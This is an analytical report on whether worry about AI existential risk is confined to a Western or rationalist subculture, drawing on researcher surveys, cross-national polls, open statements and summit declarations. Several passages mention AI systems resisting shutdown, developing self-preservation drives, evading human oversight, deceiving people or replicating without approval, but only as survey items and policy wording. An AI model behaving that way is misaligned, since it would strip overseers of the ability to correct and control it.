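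Non-response can create a difference between countries where none exists. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers in both Canada and South Korea are worried. In Canada, 20 per cent of the worried researchers reply to a survey but only 10 per cent of the others do, perhaps because worried people recognise the organisers. In South Korea, 15 per cent of each group reply. The results would show that 46 per cent of Canadian researchers were worried, compared with 30 per cent of South Korean ones. Other response rates could hide a real difference.

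Payment could have a similar effect. AI Impacts offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and $50 is worth more to a doctoral student in Hanoi than to an engineer in Seattle. In some countries the payment company would not send rewards, so respondents there could only donate the money to charity.

To check for such bias, Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who answered the 2023 survey with 589 who did not. People in industry replied at 61 per cent of the average rate, authors with at least 1,000 citations at 69 per cent, and people from Asia at 84 per cent. Respondents educated in Asia gave higher estimates of risk, so including more of them would, if anything, have raised the overall figure. But this comparison cannot show whether worried people within a region were more likely to reply than unworried ones.

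That effect can be large when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that had come to hear about AI existential risk. Before the event began, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure. Small changes in the question and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference.

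AI Impacts has good replies to the suggestion that activists produced its result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it. People educated in the United States would probably have been the most likely to recognise the organisers and reply for that reason, yet the North American median was no higher than the European one. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of such machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the whole sample.

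This last reply makes the number more representative but less informative. Some of these people could not remember ever having thought about the subject, and they might well have written 5 per cent whether or not AI was dangerous. If so, their answers are almost no evidence about whether it is. The answers still show that people who aren't immersed in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky will also admit to a risk.

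### Familiarity with safety concepts

If researchers who know more about the risk worry more, that could be a sign that the concern is justified. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences AI Impacts samples from. The rest were mainly doctoral students, with a few professional contacts and some fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme that also funded the study. About 10 per cent replied, giving a sample of 111. The survey has no breakdown by country.

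Field asked how well respondents knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. Many did not know the basic argument for concern, as 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Forty-three per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

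The respondents least familiar with safety concepts tended to be the least worried. Of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 41 per cent thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the concept well. Most of the links were weaker than this example suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in the other.

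Field suggests that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments, which would mean that knowledge produces concern. But the causation could also run the other way, because a researcher who is already uneasy about AI is more likely to look for books and papers on the danger and learn their vocabulary.

The vocabulary tested makes the result weaker evidence against the charge of parochialism. One of the four safety concepts was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Knowing this phrase may show little more than contact with the rationalist community. We would expect the same correlation whether people pick up the fear from that community or learn it from good arguments.

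People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. A fairer test would ask respondents to explain why a system might resist being switched off, and mark their answers.

The way Field found respondents may also have strengthened the correlation. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge programme, who knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Recalculating the correlations without these researchers would show how much the results depend on them. Field also found that worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, which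 does not fit the idea that technical knowledge of AI systems makes people worry.

Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on whether knowledge produces concern or the reverse. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Participants' opinions hardly changed, and the texts did not differ significantly in their effects. This is only weak evidence against the view that knowledge produces concern, because participants read for less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

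A longer experiment could separate the explanations. Universities in several countries could offer a course on the arguments for and against AI existential risk, select students for it at random, and measure everyone's opinions before the course and a year later. If the arguments persuade people, the students who took the course should end up more worried than those who weren't selected, in Munich and Shanghai as well as in Berkeley. If instead worried people seek out the literature, the two groups should end up equally worried, and the students who were worried at the start should be the ones who keep reading. Having sceptics teach half of the classes would help show whether students were influenced by the arguments or by the teacher's opinion.

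In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 9 per cent among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the danger may have raised the first group's estimates, or their high estimates may have given them a reason to think about it.

### Surveys and interviews since 2025

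The 2023 regional figures are now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then, but no newer survey of AI researchers in general has replaced them. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. A larger survey in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of only 4 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from 2026, is about when AI will reach certain abilities, not whether it will be dangerous.

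*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study of risk, surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if governments and companies took no new measures. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, which humanity would survive. An Australian bank paid for the study, so the result does not depend on effective altruist money.

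The study is much weaker evidence about whether people in different countries agree. Only 8 per cent of the specialists were from Asia, and all the specialists study or manage AI risk, so they are more likely than other researchers to think it matters. They also answered in three rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. This can correct misunderstandings, but it means their final answers are not 272 independent opinions.

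Interviews give some idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Ten joined through personal contacts, including people the interviewers had met through MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers.

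Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, and the clearest division was between companies and universities. Staff at the leading companies said they discussed the possibility regularly and their managers encouraged it. Academics were more doubtful, and one participant said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some company staff said that the leading labs attract people who already believe. The AI Impacts survey found no such division, with medians of 5 per cent in both industry and academia, but most people in industry don't work at the few companies Field and colleagues had in mind.

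The interviews contain only a few remarks about other countries. A professor at a Chinese university had written about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and said people there thought it was impossible or years away. The professor described Chinese AI companies as practical businesses that "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants with German and British perspectives reported similar scepticism, and a doctoral student in a neighbouring science, not AI itself, contrasted it with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

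Field and colleagues warn that these international comparisons are speculative because their data are limited. Most of the remarks are also second-hand. The Chinese professor was describing other people's opinions and seems not to have shared them, since he or she expected companies to remove humans from AI research "by all means" once humans became the bottleneck.

The scepticism described in the interviews is about an intelligence explosion, not extinction. An intelligence explosion is one of the main steps in the usual argument for extinction, but someone who rejects it can still expect people to lose control of AI gradually. This may partly explain why the interviews seem to conflict with the 2023 survey, in which researchers educated in Asia expected powerful AI sooner than others did and gave at least as high a probability of disaster. The two studies also cover different people. Most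 Weibo users are not AI researchers, and many of the survey's respondents educated in Asia may have left years ago. A survey could show whether the mindset is local by asking researchers in Beijing, Berlin, London and San Francisco the same questions in their own languages, and recording where they had studied and worked.

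## Comparing public opinion across countries

People may tell a pollster that they worry about AI because they expect to lose their jobs, dislike their child's chatbot or think machines will kill everyone. Most international polls do not separate these reasons, so a high level of worry in Brazil or Kenya is not yet evidence that people there share the fear of extinction.

Polls often don't distinguish between three attitudes: general unease about AI or its everyday effects (such as lost jobs or faked videos), fear of losing control of AI systems, and the belief that AI could kill everyone. A person can hold any of these without the others.

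Pollsters have asked about general feelings towards AI far more often than about loss of control or extinction. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 poll questions, contains 161 about general feelings, from 37 countries. It has only 12 about superintelligence and loss of control and 13 in its largest group about extinction or catastrophe, with each group covering 10 countries. On average, 62 per cent of respondents expressed concern about loss of control and 49 per cent about extinction or catastrophe. Greater concern about loss of control makes sense, since people could lose control of AI without dying out, but the wording of the questions varies too much for the size of the gap to mean much.

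Even polls of general feeling about AI can seem to contradict one another. In September 2026, two American polling organisations published surveys of 37 countries within a week. The Pew Research Center emphasised pessimism about jobs (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*), while Gallup emphasised hope (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Both results can be right, because someone can enjoy using AI and still expect it to put people out of work, but neither shows whether people worry that AI could cause human extinction.

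### How the form of the question changes the answer

When pollsters ask Americans directly whether AI threatens humanity, most say it might. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on another poll from the same month in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

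These questions are prompted, meaning they name AI as a danger. Agreeing is easy, and someone who had never thought about the matter might reasonably say that the end of humanity sounds concerning.

The polling company YouGov got a very different result in August 2025, when it gave people in nine Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose the three most likely. In each country, 9 to 16 per cent chose robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war.

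YouGov's question partly prompted respondents by including AI in a list of dangers. An unprompted question would ask what, if anything, could wipe out humanity, without listing answers. But a list does lead people to weigh AI against other dangers, unlike a question about AI alone.

The two kinds of answer are compatible. Suppose a woman thinks that nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity this century, a pandemic 8 per cent, climate change 7 per cent and AI 5 per cent. She could tell Quinnipiac that AI concerns her and still leave it out of her three choices for YouGov. Her 5 per cent is also the median that AI researchers gave in the surveys by Grace and colleagues. But a man who thinks extinction is practically impossible could choose AI as one of the three most likely causes. YouGov's figure could therefore be higher or lower than the share of people who think AI poses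 a serious existential risk.

Some of the difference may also be a real change of opinion. In the thirteen months between the polls, AI improved quickly and several industry leaders called for slower development. A pollster could separate the effect of wording from the effect of time by asking a random half of one sample the open question and the other half the direct one. Doing this in twenty countries would be more informative than another general survey of feelings about AI.

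Even YouGov's lower figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one subculture takes AI extinction seriously. Nine per cent of British adults is about five million people, while only 2,078 people worldwide answered the effective altruists' 2024 survey. But YouGov's figure suggests that few people outside the subculture share its view that AI is among the greatest threats to human survival.

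AI ranks higher on lists of concerns that aren't about extinction. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. But concern about AI doesn't necessarily mean concern about extinction, since the most common fears included job losses as well as misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced systems.

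Public First surveyed countries including Nigeria, Vietnam and Indonesia, and many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. This is closer to concern about existential risk than anything in the Pew or Gallup results. But GZERO Media doesn't break that answer down by country, so it could have been much more common in Canada than in Vietnam.

### GlobeScan's 33 markets

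One dataset is detailed enough to test whether fear of AI is peculiarly Western. In July and August 2025, GlobeScan, an opinion research company, surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories. It asked how serious they considered each of several possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports that the share of Gen Z respondents (those in their teens and twenties) who answered "very serious" ranged from 40 per cent in India and the United States to 12 per cent in Japan and Thailand.

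Twelve of the markets are usually considered Western: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Young people in these markets were slightly less likely than those elsewhere to call the dangers very serious, with an average of 24.3% compared with 26.2% in the other 21. Both averages count each market equally, whatever its population.

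The markets differ much more clearly by language. English is an official or main language in Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The mean across these nine is 33.6 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent across the other 24. The gap appears both inside and outside the West.

| Mean share answering "very serious" | English official or main language | Other markets | All |
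|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 32.8% (4 markets) | 20.0% (8) | 24.3% (12) |
| Elsewhere | 34.2% (5) | 23.8% (16) | 26.2% (21) |
| All | 33.6% (9) | 22.5% (24) | 25.5% (33) |

Canada had the lowest figure in the English-language group, at 27 per cent, and 16 of the other 24 markets were lower. Language accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation between markets, while whether a market is Western accounts for about 1 per cent.

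The pattern has exceptions. Indonesia (39 per cent), Mexico (33) and Poland (31) had high figures although they aren't English-speaking. Hong Kong, where English is an official language, had only 19 per cent, and moving it into the English-language group changes the means to 32.1 per cent for that group and 22.7 for the others. Opinion also differed among Spanish-speaking markets, with a mean of 30 per cent across the four in Latin America and 20 per cent in Spain.

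A plausible explanation for the pattern is that concern spread through English-language media. American newspapers, films and podcasts reach Nairobi and Mumbai without translation, and they contain a lot of talk about the dangers of AI. If that is why young Kenyans and Indians worry, Galton's problem applies again, and the nine markets are closer to one independent case than to nine. Their worry could still be justified. People who read the English-language press may have heard more about what AI systems can do, since the best-known AI companies are American.

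It is also unclear which fear has spread. GlobeScan's question mentions neither extinction nor loss of control, and the company relates the answers mainly to anxiety about jobs, citing American students who booed a former head of Google at their graduation. YouGov's results suggest that English-speaking countries share mostly a general unease about AI. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 31 to 36 per cent expected the drawbacks of AI to outweigh the benefits, compared with 14 to 27 per cent in five Western European countries. On the question about extinction, however, all nine countries were within seven percentage points of one another. English-language media may have spread some fear of extinction, but general unease about AI is much more common in these countries.

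### How far to trust the language pattern

GlobeScan's published figures cover a single generation, and concern about AI often differs by age. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *How People Around the World View AI* reports that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of those countries. Across all 25, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally.

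Pew's results fit the language pattern less well. About half of adults in the United States and Australia were mainly concerned about AI, but so were about half in Italy, Brazil and Greece. Italy is near the top of Pew's ranking and near the bottom of GlobeScan's, where only 13 per cent of young Italians called the dangers very serious. The surveys differ in age group, question and method, and it is unclear which difference explains Italy's rankings. A claim about whether Italians fear AI would therefore need to specify the group surveyed and the danger they were asked about.

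GlobeScan's sampling could have created part of the pattern. Pew interviewed people face to face in India and Kenya and found that only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI. GlobeScan's respondents had to be online. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns, in discussing a different survey, that online samples can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. In India and Kenya, those people are also the most likely to read English, so the language gap there may be larger in GlobeScan's sample than in the population. Online sampling can't explain the gap within the West, where nearly all young people are online.

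The samples are also small. GlobeScan surveyed an average of about 970 people of all ages in each market. If a quarter of them belonged to Gen Z, each percentage is based on about 240 people and has a margin of error of almost six points. The difference between Germany's 24 per cent and South Korea's 21 could easily be due to chance, though averages over many markets are more reliable.

People in different cultures also use rating scales differently. Respondents in Japan tend to avoid the most extreme options, while those in Latin America use them more freely, which could lower Japan's figure and raise Mexico's even if people in both countries were equally worried. Because GlobeScan asked about several global problems, it could correct for this by comparing answers about AI with answers about the others. If 12 per cent of young Japanese called AI's dangers very serious and only 15 per cent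 said the same of poverty or climate change, the low figure for AI would mostly reflect how they answer surveys.

Finally, language is one of many ways to group 33 markets, and anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that fits. The pattern is a good hypothesis to test on new data, such as a survey within Canada, where people in Montreal and Toronto have the same federal government but many of them follow the news in different languages. If English-language media spread the fear, Canadians who get their news in English should be more worried than those of similar age and education who get it in French.

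### Wealth, hope and trust

Several newer polls suggest that wealth matters more than language. Pew's 2026 report finds concern about AI "especially widespread in high-income countries", and Diego-Rosell reports high worry in Western countries. In Public First's poll, people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

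GlobeScan's figures show the opposite. The mean is 23.7 per cent across the 17 markets that the World Bank classifies as high-income and 27.4 per cent across the other 16. The language gap appears in both income groups. Among the high-income markets, the mean is 32.2 per cent where English is an official or main language and 20.2 per cent elsewhere. Among the rest, the means are 35.3 and 24.8 per cent.

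India shows how both sets of results could be right. Young Indians and young Americans were the most likely to call the dangers of AI very serious, yet Indians in Public First's poll were among the most hopeful about what AI would do for society. Public First's question has people weigh the dangers against the benefits, and the benefits may look large in a country where people expect AI to bring economic growth. GlobeScan asked only about the dangers. An Indian student could think that AI will make her country richer and might also do terrible harm.

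The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey, separates these feelings better than a single scale does. Stanford HAI reports results from 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. On average, 59 per cent agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 per cent said that such products made them nervous. These shares add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent must have agreed with both. Nervousness rose fastest in India, by 14 percentage points in a year, while excitement there rose by two. But the questions are about products, so a person might be nervous about an app leaking her messages rather than about existential risk.

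Trust in AI at work is higher in several emerging economies than in the West. In a University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, summarised by Stanford HAI, trust was high in India and Nigeria but only 40 to 48 per cent in most North American and European countries. If English-language media were spreading hostility to AI in general, one would expect less trust in India and Nigeria. However, the survey used online samples, a limitation flagged in the Stanford review, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population.

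Trust in government does not seem to prevent worry about AI. Only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any public in the Stanford review, which might help explain their alarm. But 81 per cent of Singaporeans and 76 per cent of Indonesians trusted their governments to do so, and young people in both countries were more likely than average to call AI's dangers very serious.

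Survey answers are hard to compare across such varied countries, even when the questionnaire is well designed. Gallup, which is surveying more than 140 countries about AI in 2026 with Microsoft, notes that a question clear in one country may confuse people in another. In many places, large numbers of people have heard of AI but never used it. Some of Gallup's hopeful results, such as the majorities in 25 countries who expect AI to improve their daily lives, count only adults who are aware of AI. Where few people have heard of it, these figures cover an unusual part of the population.

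### Differences within countries

Rankings of countries make nationality look more important than it is. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to questions about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. It found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes, and differences among people within the same country accounted for the rest.

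National averages can differ widely even when most of the variation in opinion is within countries. The share of people worried that AI would take over many human jobs ranged from about 43 per cent in Finland to 82 per cent in the Philippines. By a rough calculation from GlobeScan's figures, differences between markets account for about 6 per cent of the variation, although the highest percentage is more than three times the lowest. Even in the United States, 60 per cent of young people did not call the dangers very serious, and in Japan 12 per cent did. Whether someone is Japanese or American is therefore a poor guide to their opinion.

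The result counts against any theory that Westerners fear AI and Asians welcome it. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery, which gives some support to the common view that Japanese people see robots as friendly. But respondents in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions, and in GlobeScan's data young Italians were about as unworried as young Japanese, even though they had not grown up with Astro Boy, the friendly robot of Japanese comics.

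This evidence counts much less against the parochialism charge, which concerns a subculture rather than a nation. If fear of extinction were confined to a few thousand people in Berkeley and London, it would barely change the national averages for the United States and Britain. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for questions about extinction, and Bautista and colleagues found that people's reactions depend on the particular use of AI, so opinions about surgical robots are not a reliable guide to opinions about human survival.

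### Frimpong's review of regional fears

Critics who call existential worry Western can cite Frimpong (2024), *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, a review of 150 studies published between 2018 and 2023. It lists privacy, job losses and the existential risks of superintelligence among the typical worries of Western countries. According to the review, people in Africa worry more about inequality and dependence on foreign technology, and people in the Middle East worry more about state surveillance. Asian countries tend to see AI as a source of economic growth.

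The review is poor evidence about what people in these places fear. Frimpong conducted no survey, and supports the statement about Western existential worry by citing Bostrom, a philosopher who argues that superintelligence could escape human control. Bostrom's argument doesn't show that ordinary Westerners worry about this. When YouGov asked Westerners directly, most did not list AI as a likely cause of extinction.

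Frimpong searched only in English because of limited proficiency in other languages, and acknowledges that this may have excluded perspectives published in them. The search would have missed an article in Arabic or Japanese about machines escaping control, for example. English-language journals may also prefer African authors who write about colonialism to those who write about superintelligence, because editors could easily regard superintelligence as a subject for Oxford and California.

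Frimpong also sorted the studies under main themes of privacy, job displacement, government surveillance, economic impact and ethical issues, with no theme for existential risk or loss of control. If a study from Kenya had discussed human extinction, Frimpong would have had to put it under another heading. The review therefore couldn't have found that this fear was as common outside the West as inside it.

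It is more useful as a guide to what scholars and policymakers discuss. Its account of African concerns about data and dependence matches the agenda that Segun, Adams and their colleagues set out for AI safety in Africa. But people who write about data colonialism may also fear extinction, and the public may not share the scholars' priorities. GlobeScan's survey found that 39 per cent of young South Africans and 34 per cent of young Kenyans called the dangers of AI very serious, but GlobeScan did not ask them which dangers they meant.

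*What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research by the British policy institute GovAI, handles the same shortage of evidence better. It concentrates on North America and Europe, especially the United States and Britain, and warns readers not to generalise from them. With so few surveys elsewhere, it is also easy to mistake a lack of data for a lack of concern. If pollsters ask Americans about extinction every few months and never ask Moroccans, news reports will cover Americans' fears but not Moroccans', even if Moroccans are just as frightened.

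## Counting signatures and government declarations

People who defend concern about AI existential risk most often answer the charge of parochialism by citing lists of signatories. Tens of thousands of people have signed open statements about advanced AI since 2023, and dozens of governments have endorsed declarations on AI. A few clear outsiders on such a list are enough to refute the claim that only rationalists and effective altruists worry. Whether the list is also evidence of real danger depends on what the signatories agreed to and whether they would have reached that view without the influence of the people who asked them to sign.

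### What the open statements ask people to endorse

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is very close to the definition of AI x-risk concern. Signatories need not think extinction is likely, but they do have to think the risk deserves priority. The statement proposes no law or limit on development, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and continue developing AI.

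Much of the organiser's money came from effective altruism's largest donor. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4.03 million in April 2023, the month before the statement came out. Both grants were for the centre's general work. Collecting signatures by email costs little, so the money does more to explain why there was an organisation to write the statement than why anyone signed it.

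The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Their website names no funder. The call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must not do and what people must not do with them. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights abuses, and adds that people may find it "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control", but it does not mention extinction. The campaign does not endorse any specific prohibition, and its examples range from child abuse images and social scoring to systems that copy themselves without permission.

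The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the strongest demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The preamble lists possible extinction among its concerns, after the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The institute is based in Campbell, in Silicon Valley, and Jaan Tallinn co-founded it. It did not depend on Open Philanthropy for funding, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

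### Who signed

The signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk came from more than two dozen countries, including Pakistan, Brazil and the Philippines, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The most prominent signatories were much less varied. Of the first 50 on the published list, 32 had employers in the United States, six in Britain, five in mainland China and three in Canada, with one each in Austria, France, Russia and Taiwan. Twenty of the 50 worked for companies that develop AI.

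Other signatories had no obvious tie to AI or the subculture. They include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the nuclear winter researcher Alan Robock and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and that no leaders of Meta signed.

The Call for AI Red Lines drew more politicians and fewer Americans. Its website features 65 people, of whom 24 work in the United States and about as many in Europe. More than a quarter are current or former politicians, diplomats or officials, compared with three of the first 50 in 2023. Former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru signed it.

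Both sides of the dispute could cite the longer list on the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* page. Critics could point to Toby Ord, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, the chief executive of Yudkowsky's institute, and Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline of early AI warnings and was directing Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy when he signed. Defenders could point to a judge on Senegal's supreme court, a chemist in Tbilisi and an official in Lagos's education ministry. The organisations that signed include Effective Altruism Sweden, Peace Movement Aotearoa and a network of Bangladeshi radio groups.

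The Statement on Superintelligence had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, 5,000 of which came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, lists the statement's best-known supporters, including Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. The signatories also include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Any definition of the rationalist community that included all of these people would be too broad to be useful.

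It is less clear what the signatories have in common. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies". Stuart Russell said the statement was a request for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Rachel Adams, whose African agenda for AI safety is mostly not about extinction, signed the Call for AI Red Lines, which did not require her to change that agenda.

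The two statements of 2025 therefore show that people with very different worries will support restrictions on AI. Of the three statements, only the one from 2023 is about extinction alone, and most of its best-known signatories work on AI. Many of them are outsiders to the subculture, but not to the industry.

None of the lists shows how many people declined. If an organiser writes to 1,000 experts and 350 sign, readers see a long list of names and cannot tell that most of the experts declined. The surveys by Grace and colleagues are better evidence about what researchers think, because they also recorded the answers of people who were not worried.

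### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Within days of the CAIS statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reposted it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Five months later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay that April, led the government taskforce that briefed delegates. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the summit's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

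Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand joined a year later. The governments agreed that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They traced the substantial risks to misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and the United States all endorsed the declaration, even though many academics still considered the idea fringe.

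The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Catastrophic harm could mean an engineered epidemic that kills a million people, and the governments said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also gave no probability, saying only that substantial risks "may arise", so a minister who thought loss of control very unlikely could endorse every line.

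The governments also promised little. They resolved to study the risks together, develop policies suited to each country, support a research network and meet again. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur a total of five times in the declaration. It puts no limit on what anyone may build and has no means of enforcement, so a government gave up almost nothing by signing it.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

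After Bletchley, the wording on loss of control in government declarations became stronger once and then disappeared. If governments had formed a settled view of the danger there, later declarations should have repeated or refined it as AI systems improved.

| Summit text | Endorsers | On loss of control | United States, Britain and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Unintended issues of control" | All three endorsed it |
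| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | AI that evades oversight, deceives people or replicates itself | The United States and Britain endorsed it |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nothing | Only China endorsed it |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nothing | All three endorsed it |

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, which helps explain why its agenda continued Bletchley's. The leaders' declaration (UK government, 2024) put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as equal goals, but the ministers went further than anyone had at Bletchley. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from AI able or inclined to "evade human oversight", whether by deception,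 by getting around safeguards or by replicating without approval. This covers most of what researchers mean by loss of control. Ministers from India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the statement, but China, Brazil and Ireland, which had all backed the Bletchley declaration, were not listed among its supporters.

France had other priorities. President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot, had co-chaired a national commission that recommended spending billions of euros a year on AI. The commission's members included Yann LeCun, who expects engineers to make AI safe as they develop it, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that France announced more than €109 billion of investment around the summit.

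The AI Action Summit (2025) statement covers access to AI, energy, jobs and market concentration. It praises the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only specific danger it promises to keep addressing is the harm AI does to the reliability of information. The American government may have influenced this. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, *The Times* reported that the United States insisted that the text omit existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations. The final text does mention the UN and sustainability, so if the report is right, France met only the demand about existential risk, and it may not have wanted to include that subject anyway.

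The United States and Britain then refused to sign. Observers attributed the American refusal to the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and inclusion. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports his warning that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government made nearly the opposite complaint, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with hard questions about national security. Counting both refusals as scepticism about AI risk would therefore misread the British one.

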